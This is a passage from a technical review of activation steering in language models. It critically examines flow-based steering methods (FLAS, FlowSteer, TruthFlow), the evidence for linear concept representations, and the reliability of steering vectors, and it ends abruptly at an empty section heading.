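### A straight path across a circle

A flow can also be straight, optimal and well defined while the concept is curved. For example, in an idealised version of the loop in Llama 3.1, the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. Monday is at (1, 0), and Thursday, three places on, is at (−0.90, 0.43). The source is a tight cluster of Monday activations, and the target is a copy of that cluster centred on Thursday.

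The optimal map is a translation by (−1.90, 0.43), so every path is a straight line of length 1.95. Halfway along, the centre of the cluster is at (0.05, 0.22), 0.22 from the centre of the circle. No weekday is near that point, and the closest, Tuesday and Wednesday, are both 0.81 away. The route round the circle would have passed through both and had a length of 2.69.

The path does not show the circle because the flow was given only the Monday and Thursday activations. Those activations would be the same whether Tuesday and Wednesday lay on the circle, on the straight line or somewhere else.

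Adding the other weekdays doesn't bend the paths either. Suppose we pair every activation with its position after a turn of three places around the circle, so that Monday goes to Thursday, Tuesday to Friday and so on. The seven clusters move along seven straight lines. Halfway through, they form a small ring of radius 0.22, and then they spread out again to the full circle. No two points are in the same place at the same time, so V is zero and reflow changes nothing. The circular structure appears in the flow's endpoint map, which is a rotation by 154°, but not in the shape of its paths.

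Making the paths follow the circle requires supplying activations for the days in between as intermediate states, or choosing a metric that makes paths through the interior longer, as in the earlier semicircle example.

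## How the loss and the solver shape flows fitted to language models

Flow matching trains a network to match a target velocity at every point along a line. Where these lines cross, they bend the paths the network learns. Crossing lines can't explain the curves in FLAS's paths, because Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on text, with no lines to match. The loss, the solver and the way they plotted the paths could each have contributed to the curves.

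### How FLAS works

FLAS computes a velocity v(h, t, c) from an activation h, a time t and a short description c of a concept, such as "numerical references or identifiers". It starts from the model's own activation h₀ and takes N Euler steps over a total time T:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

The final state h_N replaces the original activation at layer 20, and the rest of the language model runs as usual. T sets the steering strength. The standard version takes three steps.

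A network called a FlowBlock, which resembles one extra transformer layer, computes the velocity. It combines the activation with information from the concept description and earlier tokens, then applies a feedforward network. The velocity is the block's output minus its input. Training changes only this block, which has 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B.

Each training example has a prompt x, a concept c and an answer y that expresses the concept. The main loss is low when the steered model gives the answer a high probability:

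L_LM = −Σ log p(yᵢ | earlier words, x; h_N)

At each training step, Jin and colleagues draw T at random between 0.5 and 2 so that one field works at many strengths. They also add a diversity penalty because, without it, the field tended to collapse early in training to the same direction for every concept. To compute the penalty, they average the velocity of the final Euler step over all tokens in each example, then take the average cosine between these vectors for pairs of examples in the batch with different concepts (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Training minimises L_LM plus 0.1 times the penalty, which pushes the final velocities of different concepts towards different directions.

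### The scores

The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of GPT-4o-mini's three grades for an answer, so an answer that fails on the concept, the instruction or fluency scores zero. Jin and colleagues tested 100 concepts that were absent from training, with ten prompts each and T fixed at 2:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |

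HyperSteer uses a much larger network to compute one steering vector, which it adds to every token. FLAS has a large lead over prompting on the smaller model. On the larger model its lead is 0.022, which is smaller than the shift of about 0.038 that the choice of 100 test concepts can cause in the smaller model's score. The prompting scores also come from the original AxBench study, whose list of held-out concepts isn't public, so the two methods were probably tested on different concepts.

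The number of Euler steps mattered as well. These are the scores on Gemma-2-2B:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.837 | 0.970 | 1.015 | 0.981 | 1.011 | 1.020 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that three steps are enough to capture "the required curvature". The drop at one step is far too large to be sampling noise, but the differences between step counts of three or more are not statistically significant.

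### How the paths were measured

The evidence about geometry comes from three measurements, and two of them use the ten-step model instead of the standard one.

To plot the paths, Jin and colleagues had the steered model generate 40 tokens for each combination of concept, prompt and flow time. They recorded the starting activation and the state after each of the ten steps, averaged each over the 40 tokens, and subtracted the starting average from the results. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plotted the paths along the top two or three directions. The paths for all concepts started in a shared direction, bent sharply, and ended in separate regions.

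The second measurement compares the directions of the ten steps. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps had cosines above 0.7 with one another, while the early steps had cosines below 0.25 with the late ones, an angle of more than about 76°. The cosines were computed for each token using every dimension of the activation, then averaged over 40 tokens, so the learned flow's change of direction cannot be an artifact of PCA or of averaging positions.

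The third measurement uses the standard three-step model and compares the total displacements of different tokens in the same text. Their average cosine was 0.294, whereas ordinary steering would give 1. The displacements still have a good deal of direction in common. If they were all the same length, and each were the sum of one shared vector and an unrelated part specific to the token, a cosine of 0.294 would mean that the shared vector was 54% as long as the whole displacement.

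### Many paths with the same loss

Jin and colleagues argue from these results that "effective steering requires nonlinear and position-sensitive interventions". The objections below, which they don't discuss, come from applying their own equations to that claim.

The language model receives only the flow's final state, h_N, so paths that end at the same state produce the same text and the same loss, even if they differ in the middle. The random horizon narrows this freedom because training runs end at different times T between 0.5 and 2. If the steps are small enough for the solver to be accurate, every state between those times is the final state of some possible run, so it has to produce good text. No run ends before 0.5, so earlier states affect the loss only through the later states they lead to.

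This leaves a great many flows tied. Take any trained field v and any vector w, and let b(t) = sin²(2πt) w up to time 0.5 and zero afterwards. The field

v′(h, t) = v(h − b(t), t) + b′(t)

moves each activation along its old path plus the detour b(t). The detour is over by time 0.5. With an exact solver, the new flow has the same states as the old one from then on, and therefore the same language-modelling loss, although w can be as long as one likes.

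The FlowBlock starts out leaving activations almost unchanged, so training is unlikely to add a pointless loop. The bend that Jin and colleagues found therefore probably has some reason behind it, but we can't infer from the loss that the reason is the shape of a concept.

Even from T = 0.5 onwards, the loss depends only on the text predictions an activation leads to, so any two activations that lead to the same predictions do equally well, wherever they lie. The training target is also the same at every horizon. The loss does not require an activation at T = 2 to lie further along some scale of the concept than one at T = 0.5, or the states between them to follow a curve that the unsteered model uses.

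### The diversity penalty can cause a bend

The penalty is one possible reason the paths bend. Suppose that two concepts need the displacements (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which share their first coordinate. If both flows go straight, their final velocities have a cosine of ½. If both flows instead cover the shared part, (1, 0, 0), and then move along (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) respectively, they reach the same endpoints, but their final velocities are at right angles, so the penalty for this pair falls from ½ to zero. Training therefore favors the bent paths even if two fixed steering vectors would have worked perfectly.

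The plots show this pattern of a shared start, a turn and then separate directions. The timing is also suggestive, because in the ten-step model a run's final velocity is the one at time 0.9T, so during training the penalty acts at times between 0.45 and 1.8. When T = 2, the first three steps use velocities at times 0, 0.2 and 0.4, before this range, and the other seven use velocities within it. But the random horizon limits how late the turn can come, because runs that end at 0.5 must express the concept by then.

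Removing the penalty lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.932. The model without the penalty also wrote much less fluently at T = 4, which is beyond the strengths used in training. Jin and colleagues report only scores for that model, so we don't know whether its paths bend less.

The shared start may also simply reflect a change in writing style that is common to all concepts. In the sample answers that the paper prints, the unsteered model writes headings and bullet points, while FLAS writes mostly continuous prose whatever the concept is. This change would add a shared component to every concept's displacement, and the penalty would then favour making that part of the move first.

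### More steps also mean more computation

Going from one step to three lets the path turn, but it also makes the edit a more complicated function of the original activation, because it applies the FlowBlock three times, each time to the result of the previous step. Jin and colleagues tested models with two and three FlowBlocks, which scored 1.009 and 0.996, but those models also took three Euler steps. They report no one-step model with extra blocks, which would have added computation without letting the path turn.

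The one-step model is also limited by its formula, h₁ = h₀ + T · v(h₀, 0, c), which makes its displacement at T = 2 exactly four times its displacement at T = 0.5, although it is trained to produce the same answer at both. A model with more steps can move quickly at first and then slow down, which would help even if its path were straight. The diversity penalty also applies only to the final step, which covers the one-step model's entire displacement but only the last tenth of the time in the ten-step model.

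A benchmark score can't show that good steering needs a curved path. Whatever path FLAS takes from h₀ to h_N, the result is a function F that turns a text's original activations into steered ones. Adding F(h₀) − h₀ in a single straight move would give the language model the same activations, so it would produce the same output probabilities. Any benefit from using three stages may come from making F easier for a small network to compute.

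### What survives

The best-supported result is that FLAS does better by giving different activations different edits. Its one-step version moves each activation along a straight path and still scored 0.837 on Gemma-2-2B, above both prompting and HyperSteer. Its lead over HyperSteer was 0.229, compared with 0.407 for the standard version, so a straight path was enough for more than half of that lead. The comparison with HyperSteer is rough because the two methods differ in architecture and training, and HyperSteer's scores come from other work.

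Information from other tokens also helped. Without the self-attention that lets the FlowBlock use earlier tokens, the score fell from 1.015 to 0.969.

FLAS could have learned a fixed vector for each concept but didn't, which is some evidence against the constant displacement claim, at least for the concepts in AxBench. The evidence is indirect because AxBench also scores fluency and instruction following. An edit may need to vary between tokens to preserve these, even if the concept itself adds the same vector everywhere.

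### When the solver becomes part of the model

The argument so far depends on Euler steps staying close to the learned field's exact flow. FLAS trains through its solver, so its steps don't have to. The loss improves whenever the computed endpoint improves, even if that endpoint is far from the exact flow's endpoint.

A one-dimensional example shows how much a solver's output can differ from the exact flow of the same field. Suppose the task is to send every x to −x, and training uses one Euler step of length 1. The field v(x) = −2x does this perfectly, because x − 2x = −x. But two steps of length ½ send every point to zero, ten steps of length 1/10 send x to 0.107x, and the exact flow sends x to 0.135x. No exact flow on a line can send every x to −x, because the paths would have to cross. The field solves the task only when it is combined with the single Euler step used in training.

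Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, found the same thing in trained networks. They trained flows to classify points and images, using solvers with various step sizes, and then swapped in other solvers. Switching to a more accurate solver made no clear difference to flows trained with small steps, but it sharply reduced the classification accuracy of those trained with large steps. In two dimensions, the computed paths of the large-step flows visibly crossed. The step size at which these effects began varied by dataset and was smaller for images than for the synthetic tasks.

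When Ott and colleagues used the same solver for training and testing, accuracy didn't clearly depend on step size. A good score is therefore not evidence that the steps follow a real flow. The standard FLAS model takes three steps of length 0.67 at T = 2 and scores about the same as the ten-step model. But Jin and colleagues tested each model with the number of steps it was trained for, and they don't report how either performs with finer steps.

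Refining the solver's steps can also change how a flow looks when plotted. *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2020) describes a flow trained with steps of 0.25 to map between a mixture of Gaussians and a single Gaussian. Running this flow backwards recovered the starting points much less accurately than running one trained with steps of 0.05. Switching the trained 0.25-step flow to a finer solver smoothed some of the artefacts but curved the plot of the inverse flow.

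Even with small steps, the endpoints don't determine the path. Ott and colleagues tested this on a case where they knew the true motion. A particle rolls with friction in a landscape with three valleys, and the network has to predict which valley it will end in from the particle's initial position and velocity. The true field has a sink at the bottom of each valley, where the motion stops. The trained field had no sinks, but it still classified accurately by pushing the three classes into different regions. Someone studying the trained field to learn about the landscape would have missed the landscape's main feature.

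### Penalising energy

One way to choose among paths that fit equally well is to penalize motion. *How to Train Your Neural ODE* (Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) studies flows that carry images to Gaussian noise. The training loss for these flows is based on the probability that the model gives to the data, which depends on the final distribution and not on the route. The paper illustrates this with two flows that fit the same one-dimensional sample equally well. Points travel in straight lines at constant speed in one flow and wobble in the other.

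Finlay and colleagues added two penalties to the loss. One penalizes the flow's kinetic energy, which rises when a path detours or changes speed, as with the earlier arch. The other limits how much the velocity varies between neighbouring positions. They included it because the energy penalty straightens paths only for the training data, and points elsewhere might still move erratically.

Adding both penalties simplified the paths and barely changed the fit to the data, so the original flows had been more complicated than their task required. The error stayed at 0.97 bits per dimension on the digit images of MNIST and rose from 3.36 to 3.38 on CIFAR-10 (lower is better). Training took about a third of the time, 24.4 hours instead of 68.5 on MNIST, because simpler paths took the solver fewer steps.

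The FLAS loss does not penalize how far a path travels or how much it turns. Adding an energy term would show how much the paths could be straightened before the text got worse. If the score stayed near 1.015 as the paths straightened, that would mean the bend was unnecessary, as it was for the images.

### Curves from principal components

PCA can't bend a straight line, because it is a linear projection. It can, however, turn aimless motion into an elegant curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied walks in which every step goes in a random direction. They proved that, with many steps and far more dimensions than steps, the position along the k-th principal component after t of n steps is proportional to

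cos(πkt/n)

Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A walk of 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. The first component holds about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, so the plot also seems to capture most of the walk. Someone who saw only the plot would describe a smooth path with one pronounced bend.

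The FLAS paths are not random walks, because their late steps point in similar directions, while a random walk's steps would be nearly at right angles to each other. Jin and colleagues also fitted their components to 4,800 paths together, while the theorem is about a single walk. Still, the theorem is a reason to trust the step cosines more than the shape of the plotted curves.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss related problems in neuroscience. PCA produces oscillating components from almost any signals that change smoothly or that are shifted copies of one another, so very different data can give similar plots. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the case of shifted copies. Suppose that every neuron i carries the same signal z(t), scaled by aᵢ, but the recordings are out of step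 by small amounts τᵢ. Then the response is approximately

yᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The second term adds a second component, although there was only one signal.

Averaging FLAS paths over tokens can have a similar effect. If one token moves by (2, 0) in the first half of the time and then stops, while another stays still and then moves by (0, 2) in the second half, both paths are straight, but their average goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns a right angle to reach (1, 1). Tokens in FLAS do move in rather different directions, so differences in their timing would change the shape of the plotted curves. The average is also over a different text at each strength, because the steered model generates 40 new tokens for each value of T.

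### FlowSteer

Li and colleagues do use flow matching in their method, FlowSteer. They split a reasoning model's output into steps and sort the steps by keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The source set contains activations from the ends of steps that reflect or change approach, and the target set contains activations from the ends of steps that carry out the calculation. The network learns its velocities from lines between the two sets, without running a solver during training. After training, an adaptive solver follows the velocity field with a small error tolerance, so dependence on a coarse step size is much less of a worry than for FLAS.

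The paths still depend on several engineering choices. Some activation coordinates are far larger than the rest, and a plain flow fitted to the activations sent them towards infinity. Li and colleagues therefore rescale each coordinate by subtracting its median and dividing by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values. They do this separately for the source and the target, so every coordinate has a median of 0 and an interquartile range of 1 in both. This removes most of the difference in means before the flow is fitted.

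Suppose one coordinate has median 10 and IQR 2 in the source, and median 14 and IQR 4 in the target. Rescaling turns a source value of 11 into (11 − 10) / 2 = 0.5. If the flow leaves this value unchanged, converting it back with the target's median and IQR gives 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 16. The rescaling alone therefore applies the affine map 14 + 2(x − 10), much as AcT would, and the flow only has to learn what remains. The flow's path also has no unique shape in the original activation space, because its start and end use different scales and a halfway point could be converted back with either scale or a mixture of the two.

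**Huber loss.** The usual squared error makes the network predict the average velocity at each position, which guarantees that the flow reproduces the target distribution. Li and colleagues instead use the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that. If a coordinate's velocity at some position is 0 in nine cases out of ten and 10 in the tenth, the average is 1, but the prediction that minimises the Huber loss is 0.11. The rare large velocity then has little effect on the flow, which changes the direction of the path.

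The paper argues that the Huber loss becomes equivalent to squared error once training has brought the errors below 1. But even a perfect network has some error where training lines cross. For independent pairs from Gaussian clouds with an IQR of 1, its errors would exceed 1 in about 18% of cases at the start of the path and 34% halfway along, so the equivalence is probably only approximate. The Huber loss was a practical necessity, since every version that lacked either it or the median-IQR scaling answered fewer than 2% of questions correctly.

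Li and colleagues pair the points by minibatch optimal transport, which should make the paths straighter. But their batches have only 32 pairs, while the activations have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, and small batches are less effective in high dimensions. If the activations vary in far fewer dimensions, batches of 32 may work better than this suggests. The pairing also uses distances after the rescaling, so the choice of scale affects which points are paired.

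### Guidance takes over one direction

The learned flow also had the low-velocity zones mentioned earlier, where activations barely moved. Li and colleagues blame the closeness of the two sets, and note that optimal transport makes matters worse by choosing close pairs. Giving both sets the same medians would bring them closer still. Their remedy is to approximate each set by a Gaussian and to push activations towards places that are more probable under the target than under the source:

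g(x) = Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − x) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − x)

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the means of the source and target, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are their covariances, simplified to one variance per coordinate. With ḡ for g scaled to length 1, and η for the strength of the push, the activation then follows

dx/dt = v + ηg − (v · ḡ)ḡ

The formula's last term removes all of the learned velocity's component along g, so the speed in that direction is always η‖g‖, whatever the network has learned. The learned flow controls only the motion perpendicular to g. The paper instead describes the guidance as adaptive, dominating where the learned velocity is low and giving way where it is high. If the two covariances are equal, g is the constant vector Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and FlowSteer acts like a fixed steering vector along that direction. If they differ, g changes with position and can bend the path even without the learned flow.

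The guidance greatly affected performance. The table gives average accuracy over the paper's five mathematics and coding benchmarks. SEAL, the linear baseline, adds the difference in means.

| Model | SEAL | Flow without guidance | Flow with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 56.5% | 52.3% | 58.0% |
| R1-7B | 73.1% | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 83.5% | 87.1% |

On two of the three models, the learned flow alone was less accurate than a single steering vector. A few questions can shift the averages, since one benchmark, AIME24, has only 30 problems and each result comes from a single run. On R1-7B, the flow alone shortened the reasoning slightly more than SEAL. But these results give little reason to think that the curved part of the motion made FlowSteer work.

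### The 5.4-fold improvement

Li and colleagues also measured how close the steered activations came to the target set. They compared FlowSteer with SEAL on three models, using three measures of distance between distributions. Across the nine comparisons, FlowSteer's distances were smaller by factors of 2.6 to 8.9, with a geometric mean of 5.4.

This is a large improvement, but the figure compares only distributions. It does not measure whether each activation went to the right partner or what path it took. The activations came from the same collection of training problems as the flow's data, so the figure may partly reflect a close fit to those examples.

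The comparison also doesn't show that the map has to be nonlinear. SEAL shifts only the mean, so any method that also corrects the spread has an advantage. One of the three measures, the Fréchet distance, compares only means and covariances, so an affine map that matches both would bring it to zero. AcT, which matches the mean and spread of each coordinate, would have been a more informative baseline, but the comparison doesn't include it.

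### TruthFlow and ODESteer

In some methods, the flow's path doesn't run between activations. In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted to correct false answers with a different vector for each question. They plotted the differences between Llama-2-7b-chat's average activations for a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, as arrows in two principal components. Many arrows followed a general trend, but others didn't. This is evidence against a single universal truth vector, although differences in the answers' wording would also scatter the arrows.

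TruthFlow learns a flow from the activation at the last token of the question to a correction vector, the difference between the two averages. Because the flow starts at a position and ends at a displacement, the states in between have no obvious meaning as activations. TruthFlow then projects the result onto the leading directions of the training corrections and adds a multiple of it to every token. The edit to the language model is therefore one straight shift per question, even when the flow curves.

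ODESteer takes its directions from a designed function instead of a flow-matching loss. According to the survey *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026), it treats ordinary activation addition as one Euler step of a differential equation and chooses the direction using barrier functions from control theory. A barrier function marks out a region where a system should stay, here the activations that go with the desired behaviour. The shape of the path then depends on which function the researcher chose and how it was fitted. Later methods use ODESteer as a baseline but make quite different assumptions about geometry. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) starts from a curved metric and reports higher truthfulness scores than ODESteer on all four models it tested. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables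 Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates the language model's layers as linear near the current activation and uses that approximation to plan its edits.

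## Evidence that concepts are represented linearly

The shape of a learned flow depends heavily on how researchers train it, so the evidence for linear concepts has to come from other sources, namely probes, steering with a fixed vector, and theories of what training does to a network.

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an early neural language model, *king* minus *queen* roughly equals *man* minus *woman*. Such analogies did not always hold. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Researchers later found linear representations in large language models of the sentiment of film reviews, the truth of statements, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. Adding vectors to activations made the models' text more positive or less toxic,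 and amplifying one direction in Claude 3 Sonnet steered its answers towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity worked best in the middle layers.

### Why training might produce straight directions

Jiang and colleagues start from a toy language in which every word is a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next word could be *king* or *queen*. The model has a vector f for each context and a vector g for each word, and its log-odds between two words are

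log [p(king) / p(queen)] = f · (g_king − g_queen)

If gender is independent of every other concept, a well-trained model should give the same log-odds for *king* against *queen* as for *man* against *woman* in every context that leaves gender open. The differences g_king − g_queen and g_man − g_woman then have the same inner product with each of those context vectors, so they have the same projection onto the subspace the vectors span. They may still differ outside that subspace. Gender is also rarely independent of other concepts in real text, since the odds of *he* against *she* change with the subject.

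Their other argument doesn't require independence. After a context that establishes the gender as male, *queen* should have probability zero. The model can only approach zero, so training keeps increasing f · (g_king − g_queen). This is the same problem as fitting a linear classifier with an exponential loss, and earlier work had shown that gradient descent makes the solution converge towards one particular direction. The problem is the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender, so the difference vectors for all these pairs converge towards the same direction.

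The proof covers one concept at a time and holds the context vectors fixed. A version in which both sets of vectors are trained requires them to start out orthogonal and equal in length. In simulations without these restrictions, with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with related word differences than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theory also covers only the last layer, while the strongest steering results come from the middle layers.

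Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow the alignment through training and across layers. Their data have two concepts, shape and colour. Apart from a shared average, the mean activation of each class is a sum of three vectors with plus or minus signs: S for shape, C for colour, and I for the interaction between them. The difference between squares and circles is then 2(S + I) among red objects and 2(S − I) among blue ones. If S and I are orthogonal, the cosine between these differences is

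α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = ‖I‖² / ‖S‖²

Without an interaction the cosine is 1, and the constant displacement claim holds exactly. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities, Yang and colleagues solve the whole course of training and find that it ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratio measured in the inputs and in the training targets. If either is zero, the concept becomes perfectly linear. Suppose instead that the interaction is as strong as the concept in the inputs (ν_x = 1) and much weaker in the targets (ν_y = 0.04). Training then ends at a cosine of 0.67. With six hidden layers, the formula for deeper networks gives 0.88 in the last one. Labels that name each concept separately make ν_y zero, but Yang and colleagues note that it can be appreciable in next-word prediction.

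If the weights start very small, the cosine can rise close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value. If training stops during that period, the network would look almost perfectly linear, regardless of the final cosine its formula predicts.

Nonlinearities can reduce alignment. Yang and colleagues prove that two common kinds of nonlinearity never increase a positive cosine in very wide networks with a single hidden layer. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B with 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, each represented by 80 word pairs. When they replaced the nonlinearity in the last feedforward block with the identity function, alignment rose for all 18 concepts, and the average accuracy of probes on new examples rose by about one percentage point.

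The exact solutions assume a squared-error loss, an output layer that is always optimal, and a very symmetric dataset, so they can't predict the cosine for politeness in a real model. They do show how a concept can fail the constant displacement test without any curvature. In the example, the direction for shape depends on colour because the two concepts interact, and there are only four class averages, with no points between them to form a curve.

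### Room for many directions

A language model presumably needs far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that each concept can still have its own direction, as long as only a few features are active at once. If there are m features and any text activates at most k of them, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for every feature to have a linear probe whose error stays below a fixed ε.

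The construction gives every feature a random unit vector, which also serves as its probe. With enough dimensions, the inner product of any two of these vectors is below ε/k, where k is the number of features active at once. Each active feature then changes another feature's reading by at most ε/k, so all k together change it by at most ε. The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k² and to the logarithm of the total number of features.

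The paper proves that no arrangement of the features does much better, because linear probes always need at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k), even though the features are stored in the same linear way. For example, with a million features (m), 2,560 dimensions, and the unknown constants set to 1, linear probes could handle about 14 active features (k) and nonlinear decoding about 320.

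A linear probe can therefore fail because too many features are active, even when each has its own direction. The bounds require every probe to work on every combination of k features, including combinations that no text produces, so real models may have room for more features than the bounds imply. The theorem shows only that linear storage is possible, and a network with room for a million directions could still store features along curves.

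### One vector against many

If a concept is a constant displacement, replacing the single steering vector with a more flexible map should improve steering only a little. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tested this with CHaRS, a steering method built on the idea that a concept can take several forms. Toxic comments, for example, include threats, insults and obscenities, which may lie in different regions of activation space and need different displacements. CHaRS sorts the toxic and the non-toxic activations into clusters and uses optimal transport to decide how much of each toxic cluster goes to each non-toxic one. This gives every toxic cluster i a displacement Dᵢ. Each token's activation then moves by a weighted mixture of these displacements, with more weight on the nearest clusters.

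Makarov proves that if pᵢ is the share of toxic activations in cluster i, then

Σ pᵢDᵢ = mean(target) − mean(source)

however the clusters are paired. For example, let three quarters of the source be at 0 and the rest at 4, and let three quarters of the target be at 2 and the rest at 10. Pairing the large clusters with each other and the small ones with each other gives displacements of 2 and 6. Sending both source clusters to the target's overall mean, which is 4, gives displacements of 4 and 0. The weighted average is 3 both times, which is the difference in means. A clustered map can therefore differ from ordinary steering only for tokens whose mixture departs from the cluster sizes.

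The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. Makarov fitted each map on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, had the steered models continue 3,000 toxic prompts, and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. With the settings in the released CHaRS code, the mixing proportions stayed close to the cluster sizes. At a strength of 2, about half of the continuations were identical to those produced by steering with the difference in means. Makarov also compared the original procedure, which steers every layer, with adding the difference in means at every layer. The two methods were equivalent in all eight tests, which covered toxicity and fluency on both models at two strengths. The equivalence margins were 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, where lower usually means more fluent).

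Makarov then built a selective map with 32 clusters, in which each token follows mainly its nearest clusters. Another map used the same clusters but pushed nearly every token the same way. The table compares the toxicity that remained at strength 3 with what the corresponding difference in means left:

| Map | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| CHaRS, released settings | +2% | +1% |
| Nearly constant push | −30% | −29% |
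| Selective map | −39% | −61% |

The difference in means had already removed 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite, so the other maps could improve only on the remainder. At this strength, the selective map still removed clearly more toxicity, and its text was more fluent at equal toxicity. But the nearly constant push achieved much of this additional reduction, and on Gemma the selective map's advantage over it in reducing toxicity was not statistically significant.

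A method can evidently beat the difference in means by using a better constant vector. This could also explain FLAS's advantage over fixed steering vectors, since no one has compared FLAS with the best constant vector available. Makarov didn't run the equivalent control, which would push every token by the selective map's average displacement. The results also depend somewhat on which toxicity classifier is used. On Gemma, only one of two other classifiers confirmed the selective map's advantage.

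### Direction and length

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both the activation's direction and its length. Some recent methods instead rotate the activation towards the concept vector and keep its length fixed, on the theory that length carries no information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested that theory on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained one set of linear probes on the activations, one on the activations rescaled to length 1, and one on the lengths alone. The probes trained on rescaled activations performed almost as well as those trained on the originals, while the probes trained on lengths performed close to chance.

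This fits the idea of a concept as a direction, but it also allows steering paths to curve. For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the concept direction (1, 0). Rotating the activation along a circle to (4, 3) raises the cosine to 0.8, and so does adding 2.33 to its first coordinate, which gives (5.33, 4). Both results point in the same direction, but the addition follows a straight line, while the rotation follows an arc because it keeps the length fixed.

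When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept vector, also lengthening them by 20% improved fluency, cutting perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The concept scores changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for the text's other information. That explanation is doubtful, because lengthening the whole vector keeps its parts in the same proportions, and these models normalise each activation before a layer processes it. However, a longer vector turns less when later layers add their outputs to it.

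The steering experiments cover a single layer in each model, three-quarters of the way through. The probes cover many layers, but only concepts that are either present or absent, so they don't test whether length encodes degrees of a concept, such as how positive a review is.

### When steering vectors fail

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports steering Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. For each dataset, Braun used the difference in means from 250 pairs of activations as the steering vector, then measured how it changed the model's preference between the answers to 500 other questions. The average effect was in the right direction, but the preference moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with a range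 of 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two geometric measures predicted which datasets would be hard to steer. One is the average cosine between the individual differences, h(with) − h(without), and their mean, which is the steering vector. The other is the distance between the two groups of activations along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Datasets with lower values of either measure tended to have weaker steering effects and more answers that moved the wrong way.

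The individual differences pointed in different directions even in the best datasets. Because such differences partly cancel when averaged, they were on average about twice as long as the steering vector in the best datasets and more than four times as long in the worst. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would mean average cosines with the steering vector of ½ and at most ¼, compared with 1 for a constant displacement.

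Braun's measurements don't establish the conclusion that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. Curvature could explain the low agreement between the individual differences, but so could variation in wording. If every pair contained the same displacement v plus an unrelated difference due to wording, the individual differences would scatter around v and partly cancel, as Braun found. The displacement could also depend on context, as in the example of shape and colour, or a dataset could mix several behaviours.

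Sampling error is a less likely explanation here. If the scatter is random and the differences are four times as long as their average, a vector from 250 pairs should be within about 14° of the true average. With only 10 pairs, the error would be about 51°, so a failure would be almost no evidence about geometry.

A steering vector averaged over a large sample can be precise and still represent something other than the intended behaviour. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, for example with instructions or worked examples added, and the average cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour was as low as 0.07. No prompt type was consistently better, and datasets that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. This makes it less likely that one badly worded prompt format caused the difficulty, but all seven types used the same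 underlying questions.

Braun also reports that, even in a dataset that was hard to steer, a trained linear classifier completely separated the two groups of activations. But Braun fitted the classifier to 1,000 activations and then plotted the same 1,000. Llama 2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, where a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labelled. The separation would be evidence that the behaviour was linear along a different direction only if it also held for activations not used to fit the classifier.

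### How far a successful vector reaches

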